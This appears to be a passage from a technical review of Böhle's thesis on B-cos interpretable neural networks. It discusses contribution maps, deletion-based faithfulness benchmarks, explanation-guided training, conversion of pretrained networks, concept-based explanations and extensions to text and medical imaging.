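Input×Gradient uses the true gradient, (0.984, −0.288), which includes the effect of the input on the cosine. Shapley values average the change each input causes when the inputs are added to (0, 0) in both orders. All four rows add up to 1.8, but the second input's contribution is positive, negative or zero depending on the row.

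The best reply is that only the first row follows the unit's own operations. The unit multiplied the first input by 1 and the second by 0, added the results and scaled the sum by 0.6. It did not compute a gradient or process the inputs in different orders. Böhle also distinguishes contribution from sensitivity. Under that distinction, zero is correct for the second input because it added nothing to the sum, even though changing it would change the output.

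This reply succeeds, but it narrows the claim. The factor 0.6 depends on the second input, but the map treats it as fixed. A contribution map therefore shows how much each input adds to the weighted sum for given weights, and leaves out how the weights depend on the image. This happens in every layer of a deep network, so a patch of background can raise or lower a logit without showing up in the map. ReLU networks without biases don't have this problem, because their W(x) is the gradient. It occurs only when B is above 1, which is also what makes the maps readable.

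Using formal requirements to settle the matter runs into the same difficulty. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) describe it as an open question whether B-cos meets a well-known set of axioms for attribution methods, and offer a proof that it does. Under one of these axioms, sensitivity, an input must get a non-zero score if changing it alone from a reference value changes the output. The two-input unit meets this axiom with the reference (0, 0) but not with (3, 0), because moving the second input from 0 to 4 then lowers the output from 3 to 1.8 while that input's score stays at zero.

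A network can use its linear weights to make a prediction without those weights explaining the decision well. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* includes an experiment in which the coefficients directly build the prediction. With a poorly chosen last stage, the network classified artificial images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. A better design for that stage fixed the problem. The experiment didn't involve B-cos networks, and Böhle uses alignment pressure to avoid such uninformative coefficients. But it means that the evidence for B-cos maps has to come from alignment and from tests, not just from the network's use of its linear weights.

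The word "features" is also ambiguous, because a map that highlights a bird's beak doesn't show whether its colour or its shape counted. Böhle partly addresses this by applying the same method to units inside the network. In layer 87 of a B-cos DenseNet-121, he found one feature that responded to bicycle wheels, another to red beaks and a third to faces with headgear. *FaCT* (2025) goes further by breaking a layer's activity down into learned concepts. Its method preserves dynamic linearity, so one can calculate each concept's contribution to the output and trace it back to pixels.

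### Tests that remove parts of the picture

Removing a feature directly tests whether it mattered, in the sense that the decision would have changed without it. Böhle's figures for B-cos come mainly from the grid test, which can't show this. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have since run removal tests.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Any part can be deleted cleanly, and the training data includes birds with missing parts so that deleting one does not produce an image unlike those the networks were trained on. One of the paper's scores, correctness, measures how closely a map's ranking of the parts matches their ranking by how much the logit drops when each is deleted. A score of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

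The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.69 for correctness, compared with 0.59 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Averaged over correctness and two other qualities, their scores were 0.82 and 0.81, a difference too small to mean much. GradCAM on an ordinary VGG-16 scored higher than B-cos on both measures, with 0.75 for correctness and 0.86 on average. The B-cos network also relied more on the background than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. Removing a background object lowered the B-cos network's logit by at least 5% in 13% of cases, which almost never happened with the ordinary ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues, who thank Böhle and Schiele for feedback, found this surprising.

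The test on real photographs was harder. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided ImageNet pictures into 16 patches. They fine-tuned each network on pictures with one patch missing, then deleted one patch at a time and recorded the drop in the logit. They calculated the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. B-cos reached 0.314. The best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients, reached 0.255, and Input×Gradient reached only 0.07. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, reached 0.797, but its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 75.8% for B-cos.

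B-cos maps beat the post-hoc methods in this test, but they only weakly predict the effect of deleting a patch. Single deletions treat each patch as if it acted on its own, a simplification that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. BagNet comes close to working that way, which partly explains its lead. In a B-cos network, deleting a patch also changes the weights on the remaining input, just as deleting the second input in the small example raises the output by 1.2 although its contribution was zero. Input×Gradient gets the sign right in that example, but it localised worse than the built-in maps on Böhle's B-cos networks, so we can't tell from a single unit which map is best for a deep network.

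Whether 0.314 counts against the faithfulness of B-cos depends on what an explanation has to be faithful to. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified relation" between an explanation and a model's behaviour, and that existing tests fill in the missing details differently. Böhle's definition refers to a given aspect of the model but doesn't specify which one. B-cos maps exactly match the weighted sum that the network computes, but only loosely match the effects of removing parts of a picture.

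Results outside image classification are encouraging but don't close this gap. In *B-cos LM* (2025), B-cos explanations of text classifiers scored higher than post-hoc ones in deletion tests and with human judges. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies the design to networks that classify graphs, which are sets of linked points. Its explanation maps matched the patterns known to determine the right answer better than those of two post-hoc methods and one other built-in method. Such a match shows that a map points to the right evidence for the task, but *B-cos GNNs* leaves tests of faithfulness on realistic inputs to future work.

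## What the thesis concludes and leaves open

In the last chapter, Böhle concludes that a network can be interpretable by design and still classify about as well as an ordinary one. He also finds that small choices in training change both what a network learns and how its explanations look, so it is risky to explain a network without considering how it was trained. Part III adds a practical reason for wanting good explanations, namely that they can help train a network. Böhle lists a good deal of unfinished work, much of which he and others have since taken up.

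### Explanations as a training signal

A contribution map depends on the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to change the map. In two studies with Sukrut Rao, Amin Parchami-Araghi and Bernt Schiele, Böhle used this to correct networks that rely on the wrong features. Rao was first author on the study of human annotations, and Parchami-Araghi on the study of learning from another network.

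In Rao's study, people draw boxes around the objects in some of the training images. Training then minimises

loss = classification loss + λ × localisation loss

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The group compared four localisation losses, including a new one that they call the Energy loss:

Energy loss = −(positive contributions inside the box) / (positive contributions in the whole image)

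If the positive contributions add up to 8 and 6 of that lies inside the box, the Energy loss is −0.75. It reaches its minimum of −1 when all of them lie inside. The network can use any features in the box. An older alternative, the L1 loss, compares the map with the box pixel by pixel and pushes the network to fill the whole box, including any background in the corners. When the group enlarged the boxes by up to 50% to imitate careless annotation, results became much worse with the L1 loss but hardly changed with the Energy loss.

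The most informative test used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every training image shows either a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. A network can do well in training by looking only at the background, but in the test images birds and backgrounds are no longer correlated. The group trained B-cos networks with boxes for a random 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs:

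| Training | Accuracy for waterbirds on land | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

The boxes therefore improved the decisions as well as the maps. A better map alone would not prove that the network had stopped using the background, because the background can influence a B-cos network without appearing in its map. But the improvement was limited. The best network still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land, while guessing between the two classes would misclassify half of them.

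On ordinary photographs, where the same correlations hold in training and testing, better localisation usually came with some loss of accuracy. With boxes for only 25 images from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of such photographs, the share of positive contributions inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points. The rise in that share is unsurprising, since the Energy loss optimises it directly.

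Parchami-Araghi's study concerns knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". A student can match the teacher's accuracy while using different features. The group therefore added a term for the explanations:

loss = distillation loss + λ × (1 − similarity of the two explanations)

The similarity is the cosine between the teacher's and the student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts. Suppose a bird's head, its wings and the water contribute 3, 4 and 0 to the teacher's logit. A student with contributions of 6, 8 and 0 has a cosine of 1 and no extra loss, because only the proportions count. A student with contributions of 0, 0 and 7 has the same logit as the teacher but a cosine of 0, so it has the full extra loss of 1.

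On Waterbirds-100, the group trained students on the biased images, using a teacher they had guided to base its predictions on the bird. With the extra term, the students' predictions agreed with the teacher's more often and were more accurate when the background no longer matched the bird. Calculating the teacher's maps once, then cropping or flipping each map along with its image, can save computation.

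Böhle expected this to work if explanations reflect something meaningful about how a network reaches its decisions, so the result is indirect evidence that they do. It doesn't specifically favour exact explanations, though, because the method also worked with GradCAM, which had credited disconnected images in the DiFull test.

### How much training affects explanations

Böhle bases his conclusion about training partly on results from his own networks. The temperature T in CoDA networks and the exponent B in B-cos networks both strongly affected how well the maps localised. Changing the target for wrong classes stopped some B-cos networks from using the image edge as a substitute for a bias.

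He found a parallel in Part IV, on contrastive learning. This method trains a network without labels by making its representations of two altered copies of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar. A temperature τ determines which of the other images matter most. When τ is small, close neighbours matter most, which preserves the details of individual images and helps rare classes. When τ is large, distant images also count, which helps the network form broad groups. Böhle and his co-authors varied τ in cycles during training. On a version of CIFAR-10 with common and rare classes, they trained a simple classifier on the representations with few labelled examples. Its accuracy rose from 68.9% with a fixed τ to between 71.9% and 72.9%, depending on cycle length.

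Böhle argues that such results challenge post-hoc explanation "on a fundamental level", because post-hoc methods by definition ignore how a network was trained. He still considers post-hoc explanations useful in practice and says they often correlate with meaningful patterns, but he asks under what conditions they are reliable, what one can learn from a given method, and why one method seems to work better than another. He also singles out the loss function for further study. He trained his networks with binary cross-entropy instead of the more common cross-entropy, and early experiments suggested that this choice affected both built-in and post-hoc explanations.

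In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) followed up on the loss function by freezing pretrained networks and training only a new last layer, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 13 and 11. Adding the same weights to every class therefore changes every class's map but none of the predictions. In one demonstration, two last layers that always gave identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid localisation test. With binary cross-entropy, such a shift would change the loss, because the loss is calculated from each logit separately and a wrong class with a logit of 11 would make it large.

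The effect was large for both kinds of explanation. The table gives localisation scores on ImageNet for ResNet-50 networks pretrained with three methods that need no labels:

| Pretraining method | B-cos maps, cross-entropy | B-cos maps, binary cross-entropy | LRP on ordinary network, cross-entropy | LRP on ordinary network, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 48% | 81% | 50% | 80% |
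| BYOL | 43% | 71% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 43% | 80% | 52% | 92% |

Binary cross-entropy also made predictions more stable for most combinations when Gairola and colleagues deleted the pixels that the maps ranked lowest. But Input×Gradient and GradCAM didn't improve consistently on ordinary networks.

These results support Böhle's view that training matters, but they weaken it as an argument against post-hoc methods in particular. The built-in maps depended on the loss about as much as LRP's did, and LRP on the ordinary DINO network reached the highest score in the table. Anyone who can retrain the last layer of an ordinary network can get much of the benefit. The broader question of when post-hoc explanations are reliable remains open. The experiments also showed that B-cos networks work with pretraining that uses no labels, which settles a different point on Böhle's list.

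### Converting pretrained networks

In favour of B-cos networks, Böhle argues that they need no more parameters than ordinary ones, train with standard recipes and fit current architectures. He describes their accuracy as essentially equal to that of conventional networks, which is true of ResNet-50 and the largest transformers but not of ConvNeXt, where the gap is five points. He sees the cost of training as a bigger obstacle, because many developers now start from a large pretrained network, and training one from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Since B-cos networks differ from ordinary ones mainly in the exponent B, he suggests "B-cosifying" existing networks by raising B and fine-tuning them.

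Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, worked out how to do this, with Böhle among them:

1. Add the three negative colour channels that B-cos networks use, and divide each first-layer weight between a channel and its negative. After the usual normalisation, the new channel is exactly minus the old one. A weight of 2 on a value of 0.6 becomes 1 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 1.2, the same as before.
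2. Keep the ReLU units, and leave the weights at their trained lengths. The network still computes the same function, but one can now describe it as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases.
3. Set B to 2 and all biases to zero.
4. Fine-tune the network to recover the accuracy lost in step 3.

Step 2 departs from the thesis, where the fixed length of the weights was part of the reason for expecting alignment. Arya and colleagues point out that a normalisation layer placed after a B-cos layer cancels any constant rescaling of its output, so fixing the length makes no difference there. In such networks, the cosine factor presumably creates the pressure to align. In a trial with ResNet-18, removing the biases raised localisation from 47.2% to 87.6%, at almost the same accuracy.

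They converted twelve pretrained ImageNet networks. The table shows some of the accuracies:

| Network | Original | B-cos trained from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, first version | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Smallest transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
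| Largest transformer with convolutional layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Their maps localised about as well as those of the networks trained from scratch. The speed-up doesn't count the original pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who already has the pretrained network. Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than their originals, though they had also had extra training. Conversion still made the best original in the table, the improved ResNet-50, 3.6 points less accurate. The two largest converted transformers with convolutional layers never reached the accuracy of their counterparts trained from scratch.

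The group also converted the image half of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space and can therefore classify images using class names it was never trained to predict. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 version to reproduce the original's image representations. The converted model was more accurate than an earlier method that attached a B-cos network to CLIP through a single linear layer, and came closer to the original CLIP.

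CLIP's last layer takes a weighted average of vectors from different parts of the image. Maps explaining how well this average matched a phrase such as "a photo of a cow" were diffuse, but maps explaining the match for only the best-matching vector localised objects well. These sharper maps cover only part of CLIP's computation, which uses the whole average.

### From heatmaps to concepts

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what the network recognised there. In earlier chapters, Böhle left the analysis of concepts in a network's intermediate layers to later work. He also suggested using his networks as feature extractors for two other kinds of interpretable model. Prototype models compare an image with stored examples, and concept bottleneck models first detect concepts such as "striped" and then classify from those alone. In the last chapter, he adds the option of keeping a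 powerful ordinary network and putting a small interpretable classifier on top, ideally one that works with extracted concepts.

Gairola and colleagues tried the small classifier without concepts. They replaced a single linear layer with three B-cos layers on an ordinary network pretrained with DINO. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%.

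In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) added the concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an ordinary CLIP model. This small network rewrites each representation as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and each entry often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They named each concept after the closest of 20,000 common English words in CLIP's text space, then trained a linear classifier on the named concepts. With a ResNet-50 CLIP, this classifier reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's representation.

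Named concepts also let people correct a model by hand. On Waterbirds-100, Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with five concepts per class and then removed every concept that wasn't about birds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%, and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. When they removed the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%, which confirms that the classifier had been using them. The names are less reliable than the concepts. When the group deleted "bridge" from the vocabulary, two bridge concepts were renamed "prague" and "lisbon". A larger limitation is that CLIP remains a black box, so the method can't trace a concept back to exact pixels.

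*FaCT* removes that limitation by placing a sparse autoencoder without biases inside a B-cos network, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. In one example, the network misclassified basketball as volleyball. The concept contributions showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs had counted towards both classes, which helped explain the error in a way an ordinary B-cos map couldn't.

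In a deletion test, removing the concepts with the largest contributions lowered the logit faster than removing those ranked highest by other importance measures. Pixel maps mostly lacked this kind of evidence. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts are important to the network but explain little about why it chose one class over another.

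Other researchers have combined B-cos networks with prototypes, as *FaCT* notes.

### Text, medicine and human readers

All the classifiers in the thesis work on images. Böhle names object detection, image segmentation, audio and text as next steps. For text, *B-cos LM* converts language models such as BERT while fine-tuning them for a classification task, with B = 1.5 and no biases. The converted BERT was about one point less accurate than an ordinary one on two of three datasets, and 4.2 points less accurate on the third, a collection of film reviews. Deleting the words that its explanations ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by 14.6 points more, on average, than deleting the words ranked highest by the best post-hoc method did for ordinary BERT. Explaining 100 texts took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest post-hoc method tested.

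The same experiments showed a risk of alignment pressure. In a hate-speech dataset, 49.0% of the test examples containing the word "black" had the positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 52.9% of them, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 to 56.9%, and a version with B = 2.5 to 73.5%. With a high B, the model bases its decision on fewer words and can rely more heavily on a misleading one. The explanations make this easier to notice, and guidance like that in Part III might correct it, but *B-cos LM* leaves that to future work.

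*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* tests its filtered B-cos networks on two chest X-ray datasets, one of which includes images that can show several abnormalities at once. There seems to be no published follow-up on object detection, segmentation or audio.

Böhle also acknowledges that he ran no study with human participants to test whether his explanations help people. He argued that they should be easy to understand because they resemble and localise the relevant parts of the image. Two small studies have since asked people for ratings. For *B-cos LM*, five students rated explanations of randomly chosen texts, and they rated those from B-cos significantly higher than those from three post-hoc methods, both for clarity and for agreement with their own judgement. For *FaCT*, 38 volunteers found its concepts much easier to interpret than the individual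 channels of a B-cos network. Adding maps to the example images raised ratings most for concepts from early layers, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But people can find an explanation clear and agree with it even when it is wrong, and neither study measured whether explanations helped anyone predict a network's decisions or catch its mistakes.

Two more technical questions seem to have had no follow-up. One is whether image transformers can work without the position vectors that keep their contribution maps from adding up to the whole logit. The other, which Böhle planned to study, is what the connection between B-cos networks and radial basis function networks implies for B-cos networks. Radial basis function networks are an older design whose units respond according to how close an input is to a stored point, and Böhle shows that B-cos networks can be seen as a version with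 many layers. Single-layer radial basis function networks resist adversarial examples better than ordinary networks and have low confidence on inputs far from the training data.
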